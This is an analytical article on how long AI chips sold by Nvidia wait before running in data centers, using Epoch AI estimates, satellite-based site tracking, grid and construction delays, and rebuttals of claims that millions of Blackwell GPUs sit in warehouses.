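The comparison is also uncertain because the 2.2 million may include rented chips. Microsoft has arranged to use more than 100,000 GB300s through the cloud company Nebius, and has similar contracts with CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda, according to the finance site Parameter. Those companies own the chips, so Epoch AI doesn't count them among Microsoft's purchases. If the 2.2 million includes them, Microsoft has installed fewer of its own chips than the leak suggests. Accounts of the Bloomberg report also disagree about whether the 12 gigawatts include rented capacity. 李 writes that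 they don't, while ServerNews' *Microsoft намерена получить 38 ГВт мощностей ЦОД к 2032 году* (2026) says they do.

A flat chip count can also hide growth in computing power. An A100's peak 8-bit speed is about a third of an H100's. If Microsoft replaced 300,000 A100s with the same number of GB300s, its chip count wouldn't change, but its capacity would rise by about 660,000 H100e. According to eWEEK's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026), Microsoft reported that revenue from Azure and its other cloud services grew 43% in the year to mid-2026 and that customers quickly took up new capacity. Those services include much more than AI, so this doesn't show how many GPUs the company added, but it suggests that the fleet was still growing in chip count or computing power.

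### Can chips wait for years?

Zitron makes a much broader claim than the Microsoft documents could support. He attributes almost all of Nvidia's revenue growth to "speculative purchases by hyperscalers and neoclouds that take years to install its GPUs". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, and neoclouds are newer firms, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI computing power. He also believes most of the GPUs are in storage.

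Whether most recent sales are uninstalled depends on what counts as recent. With an ordinary one-quarter lag, about half of the chips sold in the past six months aren't running yet. Sales figures don't fit a claim that installation takes years. If every chip took two years to install, the whole world would have had only about 1.8 million H100e running at the end of 2025, the amount vendors had sold by the end of 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI alone were using about 3.5 million by the end of 2025.

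Zitron accepted in an earlier essay on his site, Where's Your Ed At, that some data center capacity was coming online but doubted that it amounted to gigawatts. OpenAI says its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, and its cloud bills are consistent with that. Large numbers of Blackwells also went into service at individual sites within a year of the first significant sales. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle had installed about 100,000 GPUs for OpenAI at a campus in Abilene, Texas, by September 2025. It dates the first 110,000 GB200s at xAI's second Memphis-area data center to October.

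These examples show that not every chip waits years to be switched on, but a large minority still could. Companies tend to publicize the sites they have finished, and the three developers used only about 18% of the compute sold by the end of 2025. If the stock of sold compute tripled every year, and a third of chips waited two years while the rest waited three months, the operational share would be about 0.54, so almost half of the compute sold would be idle.

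Chips missing from known data centers may also be running somewhere else. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia hardware to mainland China in 2024 and 2025, in violation of US export controls. In one alleged case, a cloud company in Singapore had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered. An outsider comparing its orders with its sites could easily have assumed the missing chips were in a warehouse.

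### Why continued sales limit the backlog

Epoch AI thinks growing sales suggest that the industry probably didn't have a severe bottleneck in installing chips in the recent past, because customers who can't install chips should eventually buy fewer. Buying ahead could hide a bottleneck for a while, but Epoch AI expects this to become irrational or unaffordable in time.

The argument depends on how long "eventually" is. Suppose that purchases grow by 20% a quarter, about as fast as Nvidia's revenue grew in the quarter that ended in October 2026, but that installations grow by only 10% from the same starting level. After a year, the extra backlog would equal about 65% of the latest quarter's purchases, adding two months to the lag. This would not be visible in Nvidia's sales. After two years, customers would be buying twice as much as they installed each quarter, and the lag would be more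 than five months longer than at the start. They would then have a strong reason to cut their orders.

Healthy sales are therefore much stronger evidence against waits of several years than against an extra two months. But an extra two months would noticeably change the correction for the lag. If the usual lag is one quarter and the stock triples every year, two more months would reduce the operational share from 0.76 to 0.63.

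Epoch AI, in estimating CoreWeave's fleet, assumes that the company times its chip purchases to match its sites, because buying a full quarter's chips before a data center is ready would tie up billions of dollars. It assumes a lag of only about five weeks by the end of 2025. On that assumption, CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100e at the end of the year, of which 781,000 were running.

The cost is a good reason to expect companies to avoid such purchases, but a site can still fall behind schedule after the order, as happened to CoreWeave itself in 2025. Amazon is rich enough to accept billions of dollars of racks early when it fears losing them to a competitor. The cost argument is stronger for small cloud companies that borrow heavily, although Nvidia's guarantees and rental commitments may weaken it even for them.

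### What high rental prices show

The cost of renting a running GPU has risen in 2026. 龙 reports that an index of spot prices for the B200, the Blackwell GPU in GB200 systems, stood at $6.01 an hour in October, about 40% above its January low of $4.29. The index excludes the largest cloud companies. Rich Privorotsky, a trader at Goldman Sachs, noted that even older chips such as the A100 still rented for substantial amounts, which he took as a sign of a real shortage of available computing power.

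High rental prices are evidence against the version of Zitron's claim in which companies bought GPUs for which there was no demand, since the price of renting a running GPU should then have fallen. But high prices don't show that new chips enter service quickly. Running GPUs could be scarce either because millions of others are stuck in warehouses or because demand is growing faster than supply, even if operators install every chip within weeks.

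龙 suggests that idle hardware like Amazon's is keeping prices high. The timing doesn't fit Amazon's new process well, because the index reached its record of $6.11 in March, five months before the first deliveries under Early Rack Receipt. With a one-quarter lag, about 39 million H100e would have been running by the end of November, so switching on even the maximum of 690,000 in Amazon's warehouses would have added less than 2% to the supply. An industry-wide backlog could have a larger effect, but the price index alone isn't enough to establish whether there is one.

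The rental price does show that leaving a rack idle is expensive. At $6.01 an hour, 72 GPUs rented all the time would bring in about $316,000 a month before costs, more than 8% of ServeTheHome's $3.7 million price for a rack. The long-term GB300 contract price used earlier gave about $208,000. At either price, an operator with a ready site has a strong incentive to install its racks quickly, but one without electricity can't do much about the lost income in the short term.

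### Buying ahead to secure supply

Neither sales growth nor rental prices can rule out deliberate stockpiling. When GPUs are scarce, a company may order them before it needs them, which raises Nvidia's sales. If the chips then sit in storage, fewer are available to rent, which helps keep prices high. Higher demand for computing power would have the same effects on sales and prices without any stockpiling.

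Deliberate stockpiling is also hard to distinguish from a construction delay. A company that plans to open a data hall in January might take delivery of its racks in August because it isn't sure its supplier will have any left by January. The racks would then wait five months even if the building opened on schedule. If the opening slipped to March, they would wait seven months, but only two of those would be due to the construction delay. Someone who found the racks in a warehouse in February would probably blame the building for the whole wait.

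Amazon's case appears to combine the two. It chose to take racks early so that suppliers wouldn't sell them to someone else, and it stored some of them because its sites lacked power. Business Insider's report doesn't show how much of the waiting each cause explains, and Amazon may not know either until the sites open.

The reason chips are in storage matters for forecasts of operational compute but not for estimates of today's total, because a stored chip isn't running in either case. If Amazon stops buying ahead once chips become easier to get, it can fill new sites partly from its warehouses, and its operational compute will grow faster than its purchases. If its sites keep running late, the racks will stay in storage, and by the time they are switched on they will be competing with the Vera Rubin systems that Nvidia is already shipping.

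## What can be seen at individual sites: buildings, power and cooling

A rack in storage can start running only when its site is ready, and outsiders can check many sites. Large AI data centers keep their cooling machines, backup generators and substations outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI uses these images, permits and company statements to build a dataset of individual data centers, most of them in the United States. It estimates that the dataset covered 46% of the AI compute in operation worldwide on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

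### Dating a site from outside

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images that are coarse but frequent enough to date land clearing and the completion of roofs. To study the cooling equipment, Epoch AI uses sharper commercial images, ideally with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, and counts the cooling units and their fans. It then estimates:

IT power = number of cooling units × cooling capacity per unit / cooling overhead

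The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page about xAI's second Memphis-area data center, lists 121 air-cooled chillers (machines that cool water and blow the heat away with fans) in September 2025. Epoch AI estimated they could support 200 megawatts, about 1.7 megawatts each.

Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. At a Google site in Omaha, its estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it first mistook condensers for cooling towers, which led to an implausible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The method doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

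Public records and company statements fill some of the gaps. A data center normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit documents list their number and capacity. Utilities sometimes disclose how much power a site has requested, and companies describe their progress in earnings calls and securities filings. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI found six sources with estimates of each building's total power ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147.

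These dates are approximate. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 doubled between its images of January 13 and April 6, 2026. From the images alone, the new cluster could have started on any day in those 12 weeks, a window about as long as the usual deployment lag of roughly a quarter. Epoch AI also dates each milestone to the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached it, so the true date may be later. Errors in the power estimates add to the uncertainty about dates. Colossus 2's estimated IT power quadrupled in the eight months to June 2026, and at that pace an error of a factor of 1.4 in power would shift a date by about two months.

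A photograph of a data center's roof doesn't show whether there are racks inside or whether they are running. In *Colossus 1*, Epoch AI lowered its estimate for xAI's first Memphis data center from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e in September 2025 because some chillers had disappeared while new cooling towers were going up. It restored the earlier figure for November. xAI may have switched off a quarter of the site's GPUs for those weeks or kept them running with the remaining cooling equipment. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to tell when a site is operating.

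The dataset's H100e figures are also a poor basis for measuring the lag, because Epoch AI assumes a one-quarter lag to produce some of them. When it doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from what the owner bought a quarter earlier. Subtracting the compute at known sites from the compute sold doesn't measure the lag either, because the dataset leaves out many data centers below 100 megawatts. Outsiders can only partly check the underlying work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method without explaining in detail how to analyze the images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its own model of data centers privately.

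### From a roof to a working hall

A building with walls and a roof still needs electricity, cooling and tests before it is a powered shell. The utility brings a high-voltage line to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. The current then passes through switchgear, the breakers and switches that distribute it and isolate faults, to smaller transformers and finally to the racks.

Batteries and diesel generators take over if the grid fails. In the summer of 2026, a transmission line tripped in PJM, a large grid in the eastern United States, and nearly 4 gigawatts of data centers switched to backup power, according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*. PJM is considering stricter connection requirements for large data centers, which could add to the work before a site opens. Some owners avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power with gas turbines or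 fuel cells.

Liquid cooling usually uses two loops. The first carries coolant past the chips to a heat exchanger, which passes the heat to the second. The second loop carries the heat to chillers, cooling towers or dry coolers outside. Technicians flush the pipes and check them for leaks before connecting the racks.

Engineers test each of the building's pumps, breakers and generators alone, then each complete system, and then the whole hall, often with electric heaters in place of servers. Acceptance tests for the racks come later.

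Grid connections and equipment for power and cooling have long lead times. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis article (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), puts the wait for a grid connection at 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026) quotes an executive of the chip company SambaNova, who puts the wait for power and cooling equipment at 18 to 24 months. SambaNova sells racks that fit older buildings, so it benefits if customers expect delays at new buildings. But SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share sale, also gives about two years as an industry benchmark for a new 100-megawatt data center.

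| What the owner is waiting for | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of GPUs | About 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Most critical electrical equipment | More than 1 year | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Power and cooling equipment | 18 to 24 months | Anthony |
| A data center | 1 to 2 years | Epoch AI |
| A very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years | Epoch AI |
| Insulated connectors for one transformer component | 3 to 5 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
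| A grid connection in some cities | 7 to 10 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |

The figure for GPUs is based on purchases of A100s and H100s, and could be different for today's racks.

The item with the longest lead time isn't always the last to be ready. Owners order transformers before they start building, and turbines can power a site temporarily before it has a grid connection. At the delayed sites in Texas and New Jersey described below, the cooling equipment was the last visible item to be completed and was still missing after the buildings were up.

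### Colossus as the fast case

xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its two Memphis-area data centers unusually quickly. Epoch AI dates their growth as follows:

| Date | Site | IT power (megawatts) | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2, 2024 | Colossus 1 | 139 | 100,000 |
| February 17, 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 | 200,000 |
| July 22, 2025 | Colossus 1 | 340 | 276,000 |
| October 19, 2025 | Colossus 2 | 239 | 278,000 |
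| April 6, 2026 | Colossus 2 | 490 | 556,000 |
| June 15, 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 |

SpaceX says the first cluster at Colossus 1 came online in 122 days, inside an existing factory. Epoch AI's dates agree fairly well, with 131 days between the start of construction in April 2024 and the first 100,000 GPUs. SpaceX gives 91 days for the first cluster at Colossus 2, but Epoch AI matches that cluster to an October image taken 233 days after land was cleared beside the existing building. In September, the site's gas turbines still weren't fully connected. SpaceX probably started counting well after the land was cleared.

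xAI saved time by not waiting for the grid. Epoch AI puts 200,000 GPUs online at Colossus 1 in February 2025, although an image from March shows the second substation still not quite connected. The site had a permit for 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks data center construction. xAI removed many of them once the substations were working. The third substation looked complete in September 2025, but an October image still showed construction around it, and Epoch AI first saw its cables connected to the building in February 2026. A substation that looks finished may therefore be months away from supplying power.

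Companies can announce capacity before the equipment to support it is in place. In January 2026, Elon Musk said Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt, but Epoch AI's images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI counted only 239 megawatts as running because it had evidence of just one working cluster. Five months later, the site was close to 1 gigawatt by Epoch AI's estimates.

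SpaceX's own measure is also ambiguous. The 1.0 gigawatt it reported for March 31, 2026, is the number of GPUs installed at both sites multiplied by the power each one needs, and SpaceX notes that this isn't actual consumption. Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites add up to 830 megawatts in early April. Some of the 170-megawatt difference may have been racks that were installed but not yet running, but rounding or a different assumption about the power each GPU needs could also explain part of it.

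These dates show how fast construction went, but SpaceX doesn't say when it received the chips. The GB300 first shipped in mid-2025, and Epoch AI believes that 110,000 of them were running at Colossus 2 by April 6, 2026, so none of those chips had sat unused for more than about nine months. Most had probably sat unused for much less time, because Nvidia sold few GB300s in the first weeks.

Spending also suggests that there was no large stock of idle chips at the end of March 2026. SpaceX's AI division had capital expenditures of $20.4 billion over the previous 15 months, with $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity that started between January 2025 and early April 2026 cost $21 to 26 billion, depending on how much of the February 2025 expansion xAI had paid for in 2024. If there were no idle chips at the end of March, most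 of the 220,000 or more GB300s that Epoch AI thinks started by mid-June had arrived within the previous 11 weeks. However, Epoch AI uses standard costs per megawatt, and rented hardware might not appear in SpaceX's capital expenditures.

### Denton, New Jersey and New Mexico

A site in Denton, Texas, was among those where late buildings held up CoreWeave's equipment in 2025. Core Scientific, a bitcoin-mining company that now also builds AI data centers, began converting the site in November 2024. Summer rain and wind kept contractors from pouring concrete and delayed the work by about 60 days, according to The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). Knuhtsen and colleagues also attribute the delay to permit problems and a redesign of the site for the GB200. They suspect that a transformer exploded as well. Their image from late October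 2025 shows several buildings without chillers.

The site then filled up, from 67 megawatts at the end of 2025 to 131 by early March 2026 and 262 by early July, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*.

How much of Denton was working also depends on the definition used. At the end of 2025, half the campus, or about 131 megawatts, was energized, but Core Scientific could bill for only 67. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026) reports that more than 16,000 GPUs were online in mid-January. At the ratio Epoch AI uses for the site, 16,000 GPUs would need about 42 megawatts. The billable figure may be higher because CoreWeave pays Core Scientific rent while it installs its racks, even if no chips in the hall are running yet.

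Across all its sites, Core Scientific had energized about 350 megawatts by March 2026 but earned revenue from only about 200, according to Parameter. Counting all the energized power as rented would overstate the rented power by about 75%. A landlord may also call a site "energized" when the building has power but the chips in it do not.

In New Jersey, the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 25 megawatts by July 2025, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that the shell went up remarkably fast, but that late deliveries and the installation of mechanical and electrical equipment held up the opening, so a finished roof would have suggested too early an opening date. The first 25 megawatts were ready around October. Some of the chillers for the next 25 were still missing in mid-December, and the researchers estimate that workers finished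 that phase in January or February 2026. Even so, 10 or 11 months is fast for a data center.

A much longer delay emerged in 2026 at a campus in New Mexico that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle as part of Stargate. The campus was originally going to run on gas turbines from late 2026, but the state questioned whether their emissions would stay under the permit limits. In April, Oracle switched to fuel cells, which would pollute less but still need a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues don't expect it to have power before 2029.

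Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the first two buildings at Stargate's Abilene site opened within 12 months, faster than any other project Cleanview had measured, but that later buildings fell behind. In the first winter, faults in power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimated in spring 2026 that four of the eight buildings were operational.

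Sources disagree on how common such delays are. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* reports that satellite analysts saw signs of delay at 40% of AI data center sites, while Oracle and the developer SB Energy said theirs were on time. Construction executives described shortages of electricians and pipe fitters. Knuhtsen and colleagues, however, barely changed their forecasts over six months. Their forecast of the capacity that the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 moved by only about 1%, and their forecast for rented data centers moved by less than 5%.

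Both findings may be right, because a site can miss its owner's announced date and still open when a cautious forecaster expected it to. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in defending its forecasts, but it usefully distinguishes projects that have only been announced from those with land, permits and equipment. A project that has only been announced can be years late without leaving any chips idle.

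### When a late building makes chips wait

A late building adds to the deployment lag only if the chips arrive on the old schedule. A large GPU order takes about half a year to fill and a data center takes one to two years to build, so an owner can order chips well after construction has begun. Suppose a hall due to open in January 2027 is delayed until July. If the owner learns of the delay in May 2026, it can order GPUs for the new date, and Nvidia's sale also happens later. If the owner learns in November, with racks due in December, it has to store the racks for seven months, persuade the supplier to wait or find another site.

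New Mexico resembles the first situation. Its pipeline problems were public in the spring of 2026, about a year before Oracle's promised opening, so Oracle had time to change its chip orders. If it did, a two-year delay could add nothing to the lag.

Some of the equipment had evidently arrived at Denton. CoreWeave's construction in progress rose by $2.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost $26 billion per gigawatt, so $2.8 billion would equip about 108 megawatts. At the end of the year, Denton was still 195 megawatts short of its later size. The spending could have covered the hardware for about half of that gap, or less if some of the money went to other sites.

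In the worst case, every chip for the Denton campus had arrived by the end of 2025. Of the 253,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates were there in July, 61,000 would have sat idle for about two extra months and 127,000 for about six. The average extra delay across the campus would be three and a half months, which would double an ordinary one-quarter lag. But the 188,000 H100e still idle at the end of the year would have been less than 1% of all the compute sold by then, so even a well-known delay at a large site hardly affects the worldwide total.

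Buyers can sometimes avoid the wait by sending chips to another site. An internal Nvidia memo from December 2023, seen by CNBC, described a swap between two of Musk's companies. Musk had given priority to a cluster at the social network X, so Nvidia redirected 12,000 H100s from Tesla to X. In return, Tesla was to get the 12,000 that X had ordered for January and June. The swap didn't change Nvidia's total sales.

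Swaps have probably become harder since then, because newer racks don't fit many older halls. SambaNova's executive says these racks can need reinforced floors and as much as 250 kilowatts each. A company with several modern sites under construction has more options than one waiting for a single landlord. But even Amazon, which has many sites, was keeping finished racks in warehouses in 2026 because some sites lacked electricity, according to the Business Insider report on its internal emails.

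### The Texas grid review

A political decision could delay many sites at once. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers seeking a connection to the main Texas grid, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The state's utility commission and the grid operator, ERCOT, must complete the audit before any project moves forward and refuse to connect projects that don't comply. ERCOT was considering connection requests totaling about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and data centers accounted for about 90% of the requested power, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects*.

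ERCOT responded by postponing the notices for Batch Zero, its first joint review of a large group of proposed data centers, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. At first it was unclear how long the pause would last (E&E News, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). Later in August, ERCOT said it aimed to finish the governor's audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). The audit includes a survey of more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

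The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the pause affected 49.8 gigawatts of projects, about 20% of the US pipeline, Data Center World reported. If all of that were IT power, it could run about 55 million H100e in GB300 racks. Vendors had sold only about 50 million H100e worldwide, counting all kinds of chips, by the end of November 2026, so the affected capacity is far too large for most of the projects to have bought their chips already. For most of them, a pause of a few months would delay chip purchases without changing the lag.

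The exceptions are nearly finished sites that have already received racks but still need approval to draw grid power. Nobody has published a count of them. If they totaled 1 gigawatt of IT power, about 1.1 million H100e would sit idle, and the worldwide operational share would be about two percentage points lower until the sites were connected. On-site generation could reduce the number of idle chips, but only for owners who already have turbines or fuel cells, because new turbines can take years to arrive.

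The audit might shorten later waits. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 gigawatts of the Texas requests phantom demand, from projects unlikely to be built. They found that speculative applications had already slowed after an earlier state law required applicants to prove control of their land and pay at least $100,000 for a study. With fewer such requests, ERCOT could study serious projects sooner. But the legislature meets in January 2027, and Troutman Pepper Locke expects the utility commission to ask for wider powers over data centers. Owners who order racks for Texas sites before the new rules are settled risk having to store them.

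## Comparing chips sold with electricity supplied

Instead of checking sites one at a time, an analyst can add up all the chips sold and ask whether data centers have enough electricity to run them. The IT power the chips would need is:

IT power needed = chips sold × server watts per chip × overhead factor

The overhead factor is the allowance for other computing equipment described earlier. Its median is 1.14, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 1.00 to 1.35. Epoch AI's figure for a GPU in a GB200 system is 1,833 watts, including its share of the rest of the server. At the median overhead, a million of these GPUs would need about 2.1 gigawatts. If data centers added less power than that over the period in which the chips were sold, some of the chips may not be installed.

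### The dispute over six million Blackwells

In October 2025, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs over the previous four quarters. An X user called Kakashii later questioned that number, according to Benzinga's *Michael Burry Asks For Photos Of Warehoused Nvidia GPUs*. Kakashii assumed that 65% to 70% of the GPUs had gone to US data centers and calculated that those GPUs would need 8.5 to 11 gigawatts. By Kakashii's estimate, the United States had added only about 8.5 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2024 and 2025 combined.

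*RE: Data Centre news* (2025), an investor-forum post that quotes the thread, breaks this down into 3.8 to 4.2 gigawatts in 2024 and 4.5 to 5.0 in 2025. Kakashii noted that the numbers matched only if every new data center used Nvidia chips alone and those built in 2024 had sat unused until Blackwell chips arrived.

The investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, shared the thread in December 2025 and asked for photographs or other proof of Nvidia GPUs stored "in mass quantities". He wrote that some people had contacted him but he needed more. Burry had already argued publicly that Nvidia's prospects were poor. The company didn't immediately respond to Benzinga.

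Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's sales in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e, or about 1.2 million GPUs if nearly all were Blackwells. With an ordinary one-quarter lag between sale and operation, none of those GPUs would have been in operation at the end of the year, and they would have been enough to fill 16,000 racks. Photographs of full warehouses therefore wouldn't have been enough to prove Burry right. He would have needed to show that chips had been in storage for much longer than a quarter.

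### Two dies in each package

The dispute comes largely from a misunderstanding about what Nvidia counts as a GPU. Each Blackwell package contains two dies, or pieces of silicon, and most people call the whole package one GPU. Epoch AI points out that small print on Huang's slide listed Blackwell as "2 GPUs per chip". Huang's 6 million GPUs were therefore dies, and Nvidia had shipped 3 million GPUs in the usual sense. Counted the same way, a rack with 72 packages has 144 GPUs.

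Nvidia has changed how it counts GPUs more than once. SemiAnalysis described a planned server board, the B300 NVL16, with 16 single-die packages instead of 8 two-die packages. Both versions have 16 dies, but counting packages gives the new board twice as many GPUs.

Kakashii's own check against Nvidia's revenue pointed to the mistake. Kakashii put revenue since Blackwell's launch at about $121 billion, enough for only about 4 million units. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, that revenue would equal sales of 2.9 to 3.7 million GPUs, and some of it came from Hopper chips. The revenue is therefore compatible with sales of 3 million Blackwells but not 6 million.

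The thread's power figures imply 2,200 to 2,600 watts per GPU, which is reasonable for a whole package with some cooling included. Kakashii's error was to apply that wattage to each die. Redoing the sum with Epoch AI's figures gives:

| Blackwell GPUs | Overhead factor | IT power worldwide | IT power in the US (65–70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million (dies counted as GPUs) | 1.14 | 12.5 GW | 8.2–8.8 GW |
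| 3 million | 1.14 | 6.3 GW | 4.1–4.4 GW |
| 3 million | 1.00 | 5.5 GW | 3.6–3.8 GW |
| 3 million | 1.35 | 7.4 GW | 4.8–5.2 GW |

These rows treat every Blackwell chip as part of a GB200. More than a third were probably the newer B300s, which use slightly more power, but counting that extra power adds only about 0.1 gigawatts worldwide.

The corrected figure is about half of the 8.5 gigawatts added. Kakashii also remarked that, because of power delays, only about half of each year's new capacity is delivered within that year. But the capacity delayed in 2024 arrives in 2025, so only about 2.4 gigawatts would still be missing at the end of 2025. The remaining 6.1 gigawatts would be more than enough for the Blackwells.

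The thread also compared data centers with new power plants. The US installed nearly 26 gigawatts of generating capacity between January and August 2025, most of it solar. This comparison is a poor test of whether chips are running, because data centers can also draw on existing plants.

### What all the chips sold would need

Other chips besides Blackwells also needed space in the new data centers, so a fair comparison has to include them. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 at full power would take about 30 gigawatts worldwide, including cooling. It gets this figure by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5.

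Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026), citing a Stanford report, describes 29.6 gigawatts as the power AI data centers "were using" by late 2025, including 11.8 for the chips themselves. This seems to be Epoch AI's estimate, since it has the same 2.5 ratio of total power to chip power and the same comparison with New York State's peak demand. That estimate is of the power the chips sold could draw, rather than their actual use. Epoch AI says AI data centers typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. If 80% of the chips sold were running at those rates, actual use was about 14 to 19 gigawatts.

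Even the multiplier is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a data center's total draw at about twice its chips' rated power. Using 2 instead of 2.5 would lower the total by 6 gigawatts, about as much as all the chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 would need.

The multiplier for IT power alone is smaller. Epoch AI uses 1.74 for GB200 racks, which converts 11.8 gigawatts of rated chip power to about 21 gigawatts of IT power. Chips sold before 2024 account for roughly 3 gigawatts of that. Multiplying the remaining 18 gigawatts by Kakashii's US share gives about 12 gigawatts in the United States.

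That is 3.5 gigawatts more than the 8.5 gigawatts added there in the same two years. Vendors sold about 4.5 million H100e worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, which would need about 4 gigawatts of IT power, including 2.8 gigawatts in the US. A one-quarter lag would leave 2.8 gigawatts' worth of US chips waiting to be switched on at the end of the year, and a two-quarter lag about 5. The 3.5-gigawatt gap falls between those figures, so the comparison, taken at face value, suggests a lag of one to two quarters.

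It would be a mistake to rely on that result. Not all of the 8.5 gigawatts was for AI chips. At Microsoft, for example, only about 2 of 12 gigawatts reportedly were. Estimates of how much capacity the US added also differ widely:

| Estimate for 2025 | Capacity added |
|---|---|
| CBRE, a property company (net absorption in the main US markets) | 2.5 GW |
| Zitron | About 3 GW of IT power |
| Kakashii | 4.5–5.0 GW |
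| Other reports of 0.7 to 2 GW a quarter | 2.8–8 GW |

Where's Your Ed At cites CBRE's figure and the quarterly range, and daily.dev's *The AI Industry Is Lying To You* summarizes Zitron's estimate. Net absorption is the increase in the space tenants occupy. CBRE's figure covers only the main markets, so it probably excludes campuses such as xAI's near Memphis.

US-based chips sold in 2025 would need about 8 gigawatts. How much the backlog of chips waiting to be switched on grew that year depends on the estimate of new data center capacity. If data centers added 8 gigawatts, the backlog hardly grew. If they added 3, chips needing 5 gigawatts joined it, which would imply a lag of about two quarters or more.

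Zitron's 3 gigawatts looks too low. OpenAI reported 1.3 gigawatts more capacity at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, xAI's two sites near Memphis added about 0.35, and Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had more than 0.6 late in the year. If all of that was new US capacity, only about 0.8 of the 3 gigawatts would be left for Google, Meta and everyone else. But some of OpenAI's capacity may have been abroad or in older buildings that other customers had used.

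### Two million Blackwells in warehouses?

In May 2026, Zitron took the argument further on Where's Your Ed At. He didn't believe more than 1 million Blackwells were running, which would leave 2 million in warehouses. Nvidia had sold all 3 million more than six months earlier, so even a two-quarter lag couldn't explain that many idle chips.

The installation rate Nvidia has described doesn't fit the claim either. Epoch AI cites a statement from Nvidia that the largest cloud companies were deploying almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week by April 2025. At that rate, they would have deployed a million GPUs in 14 weeks. But Nvidia may have meant deliveries rather than installations, and overheating was delaying many GB200 racks around that time.

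Zitron supports his claim mainly by listing Microsoft data centers that he found unfinished. The list is useful evidence about those sites, but Microsoft doesn't announce every building and also rents capacity from other companies. Zitron also makes a unit error when he converts Microsoft's claimed additions into chips. He equates 2.96 gigawatts of IT power with around 284,600 H100s, or 10,400 watts each, which is roughly what a server with eight H100s uses. At Epoch AI's figure of about 1,450 watts per GPU, 2.96 gigawatts could run about 2 million H100s.

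He also wrote that nobody had yet built a 1-gigawatt data center. By November, New Carlisle had reached 1,037 megawatts of operational IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

### The comparison in 2026

More recent data allow a similar comparison for the whole world. In July 2026, the 99 AI data centers in Epoch AI's dataset had 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other building loads. The dataset covered an estimated 46% of the world's operational compute in December. If it covered the same share of IT power in July, the world total was about 34 gigawatts, with a range of 20 to 52 because of the uncertainty in that share.

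The amount sold by then has to be extrapolated from the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the stock has since grown 2.7-fold a year, and a megawatt can run about 1,100 H100e of the newer chips, the results for mid-July are:

| Basis | IT power |
|---|---|
| Every sold chip running | 34 GW |
| One-quarter lag | 27 GW |
| Two-quarter lag | 22 GW |
| Scaled up from the 99 sites | 34 GW (20–52 GW) |

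The central estimate from the sites happens to match the case with no lag. But its interval also includes lags of more than two quarters, and the upper end would require far more chips than vendors had sold. The sites may also have made up a different share of the total in July than in December, and their share of the world's power may differ from their share of its compute.

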